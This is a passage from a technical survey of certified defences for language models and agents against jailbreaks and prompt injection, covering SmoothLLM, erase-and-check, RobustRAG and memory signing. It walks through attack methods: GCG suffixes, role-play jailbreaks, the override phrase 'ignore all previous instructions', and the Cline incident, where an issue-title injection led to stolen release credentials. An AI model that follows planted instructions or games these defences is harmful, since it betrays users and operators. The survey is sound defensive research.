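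With at least eight copies and randomly swapped characters, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. The researchers also adapted GCG to attack a smooth approximation of the defended model, but the resulting suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. SmoothLLM requires *N* model runs per prompt and reduces accuracy somewhat. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

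SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the certificate for images, although both use noise and voting. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the attack except its size, whereas SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack fails once enough characters in its suffix are changed. That assumption is a large part of what a defender would want to prove. The guarantee doesn't cover a suffix of the same length that still works after those changes, and a defender can't tell from the prompt alone which kind of suffix it contains.

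### A probabilistic version

The assumption was also false for the attacks it was based on. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) measured how often GCG and PAIR attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models still worked after a given number of character changes. The success rate declined gradually and didn't drop to zero at a sharp threshold.

They therefore call a suffix (*k*, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak still works with a probability of at most ε once at least *k* of its characters have changed. The probability that a single copy is safe becomes

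α ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability of choosing at least *k* characters in the suffix)

and the vote works as before. Setting ε to 0 essentially restores the original assumption.

In the paper's worked example, a company wants at least a 95% chance of stopping GCG-style attacks on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. The attack's measured success rate after *k* character changes is roughly 0.292 × *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013, which falls below 0.05 at *k* = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, the defence changes 24 characters, and at least six of them fall in the suffix 98% of the time, which gives α ≥ 0.93. The paper recommends using ten copies, which makes the vote safe more than 99.9% of the time.

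The weakness of this guarantee is that ε is measured on known attacks. If a new suffix survived half of all such changes, the lower bound on α would drop to 0.49 and the guaranteed success rate with ten copies to about 60%. The formula is correct for any ε, but nobody can know the right value for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the defence. The result is therefore useful for choosing settings against attacks the defender has already measured, but it isn't a certificate in the sense used for images.

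### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defence that needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is. It uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to *d* tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing the last 1 to *d* tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions as harmful.

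The proof takes one step. Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt *P*, and an attacker appends up to *d* tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly *P*, which the filter flags, so the defence rejects the prompt whichever tokens the attacker chose.

Under any allowed attack, the defence therefore catches at least the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches with no attack. Measuring this minimum requires only a set of clean harmful prompts. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 such prompts, and DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test set. The certified detection rates are therefore 92% and 100%, and they don't fall as *d* increases. They do depend on the test prompts, and a filter may miss kinds of harmful request that the test set lacks.

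What grows with *d* is the number of checks, and it grows much faster when the attacker has more freedom. For a prompt of 100 tokens:

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Two such blocks | over a million |
| Up to 6 single tokens scattered anywhere | about 1.3 billion |

For scattered tokens, the number of versions grows roughly as *n*^*d*, where *n* is the prompt length. With DistilBERT and the fairly short prompts in the experiments, checking took 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. A single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds.

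More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm, because the defence rejects a prompt if any version of it is labelled harmful. If a filter wrongly flagged each version of a safe prompt with an independent probability of 0.1%, a defence that checked 1,800 versions would reject 83% of safe prompts. Real errors are far from independent, and the measured results were much better. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the defence accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When the attacker could insert a block anywhere, accuracy fell faster for Llama 2, and the researchers tested blocks of only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT stayed above 98%, probably because its training data included shortened versions of safe prompts.

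Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on the filter in under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it gives no certificate, because it may skip the version with exactly the adversarial text removed.

### Jailbreaks that rephrase the request

Both SmoothLLM and erase-and-check treat a jailbreak as a harmful request plus some added text. Many jailbreaks instead put the request inside a story or a role-play, where no separate piece of text makes the attack succeed. In an August audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested both defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 prompts of this general kind from more than 40 public sources.

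The predictions for what should happen if the defences' assumptions fail were written down before the data were examined. Changing a few characters doesn't alter what a role-play prompt is about, so SmoothLLM's perturbed copies should behave like the original. Erasing the end of the prompt doesn't expose a plain harmful request, so erase-and-check should do no better when it erases more.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
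|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

The figures are attack success rates, and the averages fit both predictions. The average attack success rate against erase-and-check was 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

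Pratap and colleagues emphasize the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 as evidence that SmoothLLM can make a model less safe. They suggest that the altered characters disturb the model's refusals more than they disturb the attack. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it can't make a jailbreak succeed that would otherwise have failed. The rise from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check on DeepSeek-R1 must come from random variation between runs or some other feature of the test, and the 14-point rise on Phi-4 isn't much larger. The Phi-4 result is statistically significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.03), but the researchers made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

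The finding that neither defence gave reliable protection is more convincing, though it comes mainly from two models, because the other four refused every prompt without any defence. The prompts were already public and had not been adapted to the defences, so an attacker who designs prompts against a known defence should do at least as well.

All of this is consistent with the mathematics. SmoothLLM's calculation applies only to suffixes that a few character changes can disable, and erase-and-check's theorem applies only to prompts that contain a harmful request the filter already recognizes. An attacker can use a role-play prompt to request the same information without meeting either condition.

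As future work, Robey and colleagues had suggested paraphrasing the prompt instead of changing individual characters. The audit included a defence of this type, and the average success rate was 16.0%. A faithful paraphrase of a harmful role-play prompt keeps its harmful content.

### Limiting the output for every prompt

Every guarantee so far depends on a list of allowed edits or a property of the attack. Domain certification avoids both by making a claim about the output. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) concerns systems meant for one subject, such as a tax assistant. The certificate puts an upper limit on the probability that the system produces a given off-topic answer *y*, and the limit holds for every possible prompt:

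probability of *y* given *x* ≤ ε, for all prompts *x*

The attack set contains every possible text, so there is no need to define a distance between texts or decide whether a paraphrase counts as a small change.

Rejection sampling makes it possible to prove a guarantee for all prompts, even though nobody can bound a large transformer's outputs. It adds a small second model that is trained only on text about the permitted subject and does not take the prompt as input. *G*(*y*) is the probability this second model gives to an answer *y*.

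1. The main model writes an answer *y* to the prompt *x*.
2. The software compares the probability the main model gave to *y* with *G*(*y*). If the first is at most *C* times the second, it returns the answer.
3. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again, up to *T* times, and then declines to answer.

The software makes up to *T* attempts and can return *y* only if the main model's probability for *y* is at most *C* × *G*(*y*). The probability of returning *y* is therefore at most *T* × *C* × *G*(*y*). This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt.

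As an example with invented but realistic numbers, suppose the small model gives a good 100-word answer about taxes a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, while the main model, which can see the question, gives it 10⁻³⁰. *C* must be at least 10⁵⁰ to let such answers through. If *C* is 10⁵⁰, the small model gives a particular 100-word answer about explosives a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the software makes up to five attempts, then the probability of returning that answer is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰, whatever the prompt.

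But the limit applies to one exact wording, and the same harmful answer can be written in enormously many ways. Adding up the limits over all off-topic answers gives *T* × *C* times the total probability that the small model assigns to them. With the numbers above, that probability would have to be below 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ for the sum to stay under 1, and no ordinary language model assigns so little probability to off-topic text. The limit is weak even for a single short answer such as "yes", because a small model trained on tax advice will give it a fairly high probability. The limits can therefore be strong for each long off-topic text without usefully limiting the chance that the system goes off topic at all.

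## Which assumptions of image certificates fail under prompt injection

An image certificate depends on five assumptions: the attack changes the input only slightly, the right answer is the same for every input the attack can produce, the output is one of a few labels, the model makes a single decision, and running the model many times takes little compute and does no harm. None is guaranteed to hold for an agent that reads untrusted text, but some fail worse than others.

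### The threat model for agents

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, express the agent's loop formally. At step *t*, the model sees

*H*(*t*) = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *s* is the developer's instructions, *u* is the user's request, each *a* is an earlier action of the model (usually a tool call), and each *o* is the text that came back. The full record of a run is its trajectory, τ.

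The attacker in this threat model

- writes any text into one or more untrusted channels, such as incoming email or web pages, so that it appears in some of the *o*'s;
- cannot change *s*, *u*, the model's weights or the software that executes the calls;
- knows how the defence works, apart from secrets such as passwords, and may revise the text after seeing what earlier attempts achieved;
- wins if Φ(τ) = 1, where Φ tests for a specified event, either a particular tool call or the disclosure of particular information.

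*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model of this kind as standard in the field. The attack set is every text the channel can carry. This set is defined without reference to a clean input, so there is nothing to measure a distance from.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an AI coding assistant. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that any GitHub user can post. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, explains that the agent ran on Claude and could execute shell commands. It had no permission to change Cline's code, but an attacker could still get from an issue title to a software release:

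1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title, and the agent follows them and runs the attacker's code.
2. The code floods a file cache that the sorting workflow shares with the nightly release workflow. GitHub discards the legitimate files to make room, and the attacker plants altered ones under the names the release workflow expects.
3. The release workflow loads the altered files, which gives the attacker's code access to the credentials for publishing new versions.

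The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, however, the company deleted the wrong token for npm, a public package registry, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed an unrelated open-source program called OpenClaw. The release contained no malicious code and stayed up for about eight hours.

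Rizwan confirms that an outsider used the exposed token, but says only how an attacker "could" get it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to issue #8904, which had a prompt injection in its title. Khan says, in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he tested the attack only on a copy of the repository. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief obtained the token. The incident therefore most likely began with the planted title, though this has not been proven.

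In the threat model's terms, the channel is the issue title and *u* is the standing request to sort issues. Φ should test whether the agent ran a shell command that a stranger asked for. If Φ tested only whether a release was published, it would be 0 for the agent's trajectory, because the agent never published anything.

### A small attack

Researchers limit attacks on images to a small distance from the original because larger changes can alter the correct label. Replacing a cat with a dog, for example, should change the label, so it doesn't count as an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that attackers who use prompt injection have no such limit. They see little hope for principled defences of language models while the attack space is hard to bound and the attacker's goals usually lack a formal definition.

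The ablation formula from the previous section shows how badly this affects a certificate. Suppose the attacker wrote 50 of the 100 tokens in the context, and the defence keeps 5 random tokens in each copy. The probability that a copy contains at least one of the attacker's tokens is

1 − C(50, 5) / C(100, 5) = 0.97

The top answer would need more than 50% + 97% = 147% of the votes, which is impossible. Keeping only one token per copy doesn't help, because the attacker's text then appears in half the copies and the top answer still needs more than 100% of the votes. This method therefore can't certify anything at any setting once the attacker writes half the text.

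The defence is hardly better when the attacker controls a smaller share of the context. If a stranger's email takes up 200 tokens of a 1,000-token context, the defence can keep at most three random tokens per copy, and the top answer then needs 99% of the votes to be certified. An agent can't do useful work from three random tokens. It would be more sensible to always keep the user's request and blank out only the untrusted text, but when the attacker wrote all of that text, as with an issue title, every copy that includes any of it includes the attacker's words.

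Bound propagation has a similar problem. If any token can appear at any position, the starting ranges must cover the entire vocabulary, and the final bounds would be far too loose to use.

The best reply is that the attack may still be small when measured in some other unit. *SMSR* (2026) applies the ablation argument to an agent's long-term memory and limits how many stored entries the attacker controls, but not what those entries contain. Voting over sources, covered in the next section, uses the same idea. It requires something that stops the attacker from creating many sources, and it doesn't help when the user's question is about a single document.

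### A constant right answer

*PlanGuard* (2026) explicitly applies this premise to agents, assuming that external content should not influence their decisions in normal use. This is reasonable for some tasks but wrong for others. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check the latest message from a client and tell Bob if the meeting has moved. The assistant should write to Bob if the message says the meeting is now at three, but not if it says nothing has changed. Both messages are in the attack set, so an assistant certified to take the same action for every message would respond incorrectly to one of them.

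Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call such tasks context-dependent. Other examples are following a configuration file or carrying out an instruction that contains an "if". They reviewed 78 papers and found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook these tasks. They also tested eight defences, and many of those that had looked effective on existing benchmarks worked by suppressing what the agent reads. An agent that ignores everything it reads is perfectly stable but useless, like the constant image classifier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

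The assumption that a small change to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged can fail for images too. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies small changes that alter an image's true label while the classifier's answer stays the same. Such images are exceptions at the usual attack sizes, but tasks where the correct action depends on what the agent reads are a large part of why people use agents.

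A better objection is that a certificate doesn't need the right action to be constant, as long as some actions are always wrong. Nothing a stranger writes can make it right to forward the user's password-reset message to that stranger. A certificate can therefore rule out that one action and leave the agent free to respond to what it reads in other ways. This argument fails when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in the text. If the user asks the agent to complete every item on a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the attacker can add an item and needs no injection. *AttriGuard* (2026) excludes such cases from its threat model, and a later section returns to them.

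### A few possible labels

A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments. *CounterSteer* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make the agent call a tool the attacker chose from attacks that keep the legitimate tool but change an argument. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and the attacker changes the account number, the agent still calls the correct tool. A certificate that covers only the tool's name would remain valid even though the money would go to the attacker.

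If the certificate also covers the arguments, the number of possible outputs becomes enormous and voting stops working. Two runs of a language model rarely produce exactly the same email, so after 1,000 runs probably no single email has a majority.

*Center Smoothing* (2021) extends randomized smoothing to outputs that aren't labels, such as images. It finds the smallest ball in the output space that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input, and returns the ball's centre. A small change to the input can provably move that centre only a limited distance. This addresses the assumption that outputs are labels, but it needs a distance that reflects harm. Two payment calls that differ by one digit of an account number are very close under any ordinary measure of text distance, even if one of them sends money to a thief.

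For agents, it is simpler to reduce the output to two labels. Φ already does this, because a trajectory either contains the specified event or doesn't. This restores the premise, provided someone can write a Φ that detects calls with the wrong arguments as well as calls to the wrong tool.

### A single decision

An image classifier answers once, while an agent may take 20 steps to complete a request, and the attacker may need only one of them to go wrong. If each step fails with a probability of 1% and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

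1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Even if failures at different steps aren't independent, the union bound still applies. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, which here is 20 × 1% = 20%. It could be as low as 1% if the same runs fail at every step. To guarantee a total below 1% from the union bound alone, each step would have to fail less than 0.05% of the time. Each step must meet this limit during an attack, and text that the agent reads at step 3 stays in its context for the remaining steps.

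Repeated attempts add up in the same way, but they are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which an adaptive attack tool targeted Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some cases are evidently much harder to attack than others, so repeating the attack helps less than independence would predict, though it still helps a great deal.

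*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) presents the strongest objection to the step-by-step approach. It certifies a game-playing agent's total score without requiring every move to be robust. In Pong, for example, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away. The agent adds Gaussian noise to everything it observes. The attacker can change every observation, choosing each change after seeing what has happened so far, but the combined L2 norm of the changes over the whole game can be at most *B*.

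The ordinary smoothing theorem doesn't cover this attacker. A change at step 5 may depend on the noise at step 4, so the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted copy of the clean noise distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma that handles this dependence. They show that, in the worst case, the attacker does the most damage by spending the entire budget on the first number of the first observation. That is an ordinary shift of size *B*, so the formula for a shifted image from the section on smoothing applies to the whole game. If *B* is half of σ, an agent that reaches a given score 90% of the time without an attack still reaches it at least 78% of the time under attack, whether the game lasts 20 steps or 2,000. For Pong and a pole-balancing task, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than the measured score of an undefended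 agent under a practical attack.

A long series of decisions therefore does not by itself rule out a certificate. This method fails for prompt injection because the first premise does not hold. The theorem requires the attacker to stay within a budget *B*, and someone who writes to an email assistant has no such limit.

### Cheap runs without side effects

Smoothing used 100,000 runs for one image. At one second per step, that many runs of a 20-step agent would take 23 days. An agent's runs also have lasting effects, which is a more basic difficulty. An email assistant that completed every run might send 100,000 emails, and a file deleted in the first run would be missing in the second.

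At each step, the software can run the model several times, count the proposed tool calls and execute only the most common one. He et al. describe a similar type of existing defence, which runs a hidden second copy of the agent and raises an alarm if the two copies propose different tool calls.

The number of runs can also be small. With the smoothing procedure's confidence level of 99.9%, ten runs that all make the same proposal are just enough to show that the proposal has a majority, and 20 show that its share is at least 71%. Ten proposals at each of 20 steps come to 200 model calls, which is expensive but feasible for a task that matters. (The 0.1% error then applies to each step, so over 20 steps it could add up to 2%.)

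This premise is the easiest of the five to repair, but repetition alone gives no protection against an attacker, because planted text that appears in all ten copies can mislead the model in the same way each time. The copies must differ in how much of the attacker's text they contain, so the repair depends on the first premise.

### Control of a channel instead of distance

Defenders against prompt injection also have two advantages that defenders of image classifiers lack. An attacker may control any pixel in an image, but an agent's software can usually identify which tool returned each piece of text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) divides an agent's tools into two groups on this basis. Injections arrive through tools that read web pages, files, email or databases. The attacker targets tools that send mail, delete files, change settings or run shell commands.

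This knowledge isn't perfect. Narisetty and colleagues note that a user may be tricked into pasting a stranger's text into the request. The software will then label that text as trusted. Wang and colleagues class the documents in an agent's own search database as only partly trusted, because an attacker may have planted some of them.

The second advantage is that the defender can often list the harmful actions in advance. Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful answer" to a jailbreak prompt, but Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt injection often has a clear goal that a test can measure directly, such as sending an unauthorized email. The list has to depend on the request. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* counts an attack as successful if the agent executes any call with side effects that the user's request does not authorize. For example, "summarize my inbox"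 authorizes no outgoing mail, while "reply to Bob" authorizes one message to Bob.

Together, these advantages suggest a different kind of claim:

| Part of the claim | Image classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack set | Every image within a given distance | Every text the untrusted channels can carry |
| Property | The label stays the same | No forbidden action or disclosure |
| System | The classifier | The model and the software that executes its calls |

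Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, state such a claim formally. Call the forbidden event "bad". The agent is secure up to ε if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

| *P*(bad, given the attacker's text) − *P*(bad, given a harmless text) | ≤ ε

For example, suppose an assistant mistakenly forwards a password-reset message in 0.1% of harmless inboxes. If ε is 1%, it does so in at most 1.1% of cases, whatever the attacker writes. Like domain certification in the previous section, this definition limits the output for every possible input and doesn't use a distance between inputs.

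The definition also requires the two texts to agree on all the information that the agent's policy allows it to use. This lets the agent respond to the facts in a document while ignoring its commands. But if the policy allows the agent to use the entire text, the claim is empty, because the only text that agrees with the attacker's is the same text, so the two probabilities are equal and every agent passes. If the policy allows nothing, the claim covers every text, but the agent can't do tasks that depend on what it reads. The difficulty about the right answer therefore becomes a difficulty in choosing what the agent may use.

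A stated claim must also be proved. Alpay and Alpay tested two small models by searching their outputs for exact marker strings. They acknowledge that finding a marker demonstrates a violation, but that finding none does not rule out disclosures that are worded differently.

### Choosing from a fixed list of actions

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, treats an agent's choice of action as a classification problem. It takes a description of the situation and a list of permitted actions, and returns one of the actions and a probability for each, without writing text. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment that tested whether planted text could change Jev's choice. In the paper's notation, the attack replaces the situation *s* with *s*′, which changes the probability of each action *a* from *p*(*a* | *s*, *A*) to *p*(*a* | *s*′, *A*), while the list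 of actions *A* stays the same.

One test of Jev uses 510 cases built from InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark, by pairing each of 30 attacker goals with each of 17 user tasks. In each case, Jev has just received a tool result that contains the attacker's text. It can complete the user's task, call the same tool again, or call the tool the attacker wants. Four of the five premises hold here: the right answer is constant, there are three labels, there is only one decision, and repeated runs have no side effects because no tool is connected. The fifth, a limit on the attack's size, is missing except for a cap on its length.

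The original attack texts raised the probability of the attacker's tool by an average of 0.043, and Jev chose that tool in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%). The phrase "ignore all previous instructions" strengthens attacks on some text-writing agents, but adding it here reduced the average increase to 0.009, and Jev never chose the attacker's tool.

Wu and Lim then gave the attacker access to Jev's probabilities. For each case, a search program tried 24 of 72 variations of the text, which combined different openings, endings and numbers of repetitions. The highest probability it found for the attacker's tool averaged 0.084, about twice the starting value. Wu and Lim counted a case as lost if Jev chose the attacker's tool in at least three of five fresh runs. The number of lost cases rose from 9 to 18 (3.5%).

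Whether the search succeeded depended strongly on the initial margin, meaning the probability of the safe action minus that of the attacker's tool, and on how much of the tool result the attacker had written:

| Initial margin | Attacker's text inside a longer result | Attacker's text is most of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 lost | 1 of 1 lost |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 lost | 4 of 29 lost |

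This resembles image classification, where an attack succeeds if it is large compared with the margin. The pattern is tentative because Wu and Lim looked for it after seeing the results, and because 14 of the 18 lost cases share one attacker goal, an emergency dispatch. Because the losses are concentrated in this way, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.5% runs from 0 to 10%.

A certificate would also need an upper limit on how far any text can move the probabilities. The experiment can't establish one, because it covered at most 25 texts per case, and an attacker who writes freely can choose from far more. In one of the lost cases, the search overcame a margin of 0.47.

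The list of actions does provide one guarantee, that planted text cannot make Jev choose a tool that isn't on the list. Jev never returned an unlisted action. The guarantee follows from the interface and requires no knowledge of the model. Cline could have had the same protection by not giving its sorting agent a shell.

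## Certificates from isolating sources and taking a vote

An attacker who can write any text may still control only a few of the sources an agent reads, such as one of the ten web pages a search returns. A defence can run the model on each source separately, so that planted text affects only the answer from its own source, and then combine the answers so that a few bad ones can't change the result. The size of the attack is then the number of sources the attacker controls, however much text each one contains.

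Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question and the model answers it ten times, once from each page, with eight answers of "yes" and two of "no". An attacker who rewrites a "yes" page takes one vote from "yes" and gives it to "no". Rewriting two pages makes the count 6 to 4, so "yes" still wins. Rewriting three makes it 5 to 5, and the attacker has forced a tie. In general, the winner is safe against *k* corrupted sources if

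votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2*k* + 1

This is the ablation argument from the section on text, applied to whole sources instead of words. With only ten sources, the software can run the model on every one instead of a random sample, so the certificate has no probability of error as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same page.

### Patches on images

Researchers had already used this idea to protect image classifiers from adversarial patches. A patch is a small region, such as a sticker on a road sign, where the attacker can set every pixel to any value. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) classified each image many times, each time from a single vertical strip with the rest blanked out, and took a vote.

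A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 possible strips if strips may wrap around the edge. If each strip is 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, or 25%. If each copy instead kept the same number of pixels at random positions, about 97% of the copies would contain part of the patch. The strip method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 by 5 pixel patch, with 83.8% clean accuracy. On ImageNet it certified only 13.9% against a 42 by 42 pixel patch.

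PatchGuard, a later defence, applies the same principle inside the network. Each of its internal features depends on a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them. But features that see so little also limit accuracy, and the best defences of this type reached only about 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoided this restriction with a method that works on any classifier:

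1. Cover one area of the image at a time, using a set of masks such that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. Classify each masked image.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each masked image that gave a minority label and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

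An image gets a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. For such an image, once one mask hides the patch, the classifier gives the correct label whichever second mask is added, so the correct label passes step 3. A wrong label fails because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The defence therefore works even if the attacker controls the classifier's output on most of the masked images.

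PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with 83.9% clean accuracy. It needs an upper limit on the patch size, but *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that assumptions about the size and placement of patches often fail in practice. It also needs images with enough redundancy that, for example, a dog is still recognizable with two areas covered.

### RobustRAG

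Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the model's context. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which runs the model on each passage separately. For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes. For other questions, a plain vote would split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", and RobustRAG has two ways to deal with this.

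Keyword aggregation extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages. In the settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least 20% of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer. With ten answers, the minimum is two, so if a single malicious passage claims the highest mountain is Mount Fuji, the method discards "Fuji" unless another passage also produces it.

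The attacker can still influence keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer, because the malicious passage can supply the second count. With four such keywords, the attacker can choose among 2⁴ = 16 keyword lists. The certification procedure runs the model on every list and issues a certificate only if all the results are correct.

Decoding aggregation chooses each token by adding up the next-token probabilities that the model calculates separately for each passage. Since no probability exceeds 1, one malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If nine honest passages give "Everest" a total of 7.2 and the runner-up 0.9, one malicious passage can't change the choice. For long answers, if the lead is too small, the software uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages, which malicious passages can't affect.

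These are the results for Llama 2 with ten passages, one of them malicious. The last three rows use keyword aggregation.

| Task | Clean, no defence | Clean, RobustRAG | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

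Under two attacks, accuracy on the RealtimeQA short answers stayed at 64%, so the worst-case accuracy is between 34% and 64%. Certified accuracy fell to zero when half the passages were malicious.

The keyword threshold also stops working when few passages are relevant. Passages that lead the model to answer "I don't know" don't count, and if five or fewer answers remain, 20% of them is one answer or less. A keyword that appears only in the answer from the attacker's passage then meets the threshold.

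### ReliabilityRAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid the information loss caused by reducing answers to keywords. It also gets a separate answer from each document, then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives the full text of those documents to the main model together. If the answers from eight of ten documents agree with each other and contradict the other two, the main model sees only those eight documents.

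This works much better for long answers. With GPT-4o-mini, biographies scored 80.1 without an attack, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG. They scored at least 77.9 when a prompt injection was planted in either the highest- or lowest-ranked document. But these are measured results for specific attacks, and the method's proof is harder to apply.

If the contradiction checker is perfect, the method selects exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. For an imperfect checker, the theorem assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted and that the checker's false-alarm rate on pairs of honest answers is below 1/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of honest documents. Under these assumptions, the chance of selecting a malicious document becomes very small as the number of documents grows. The limit on the false-alarm rate is 6.25% for eight honest documents and 1.25%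 for forty, so the larger document sets that strengthen the guarantee also require a more accurate checker. The checker in the experiments was about 91% accurate on ordinary test sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Those figures measure a slightly different task, but they give little reason to think the checker meets the theorem's conditions.

The theorem also assumes that a malicious document usually leads to an answer that contradicts the answers from benign documents. Shen and colleagues defend this by arguing that the attacker wants to change the answer, for example to promote a product. But an attacker who targets an agent may not care about the answer. A page could answer the user's question correctly and also contain an instruction to forward an email. If the answer generated from that page alone looks normal, the page passes the check, and its full text goes into the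 main model's context.

The two papers also disagree about whether to rely on search rankings. Xiang and colleagues don't, because they treat rank as something an attacker can manipulate. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent over twenty years making rankings resist manipulation, so it is harder to plant a document near the top than near the bottom. For large searches, their method draws documents at random, two at a time, with weights that fall by 10% per rank. With 50 documents, the top one appears in about 19% of the draws and the bottom one in about 0.1%. This weighting is sensible for web search, but in an inbox sorted newest first, it favors the attacker's message if that message is the most recent.

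Newer work still relies on the attacker controlling few sources. In the default setting of *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method for provably robust aggregation, the attacker poisons one of eight retrieved texts (20% of eight, rounded down).

### SMSR and the agent's memory

Some agents store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later, so an attacker can plant a false note in one conversation that misleads a different user weeks afterwards. *SMSR* (short for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) addresses this in two parts. The server signs each note with a secret key and ignores unsigned notes, which reduced the success rate of attacks that write directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. This can't stop an attacker who is an ordinary user, because the agent itself writes and signs notes from that user's conversations. The second part is meant to limit such attackers:

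1. Retrieve the 20 signed notes most relevant to the question.
2. Draw five of them at random and answer the question from those. Do this five times.
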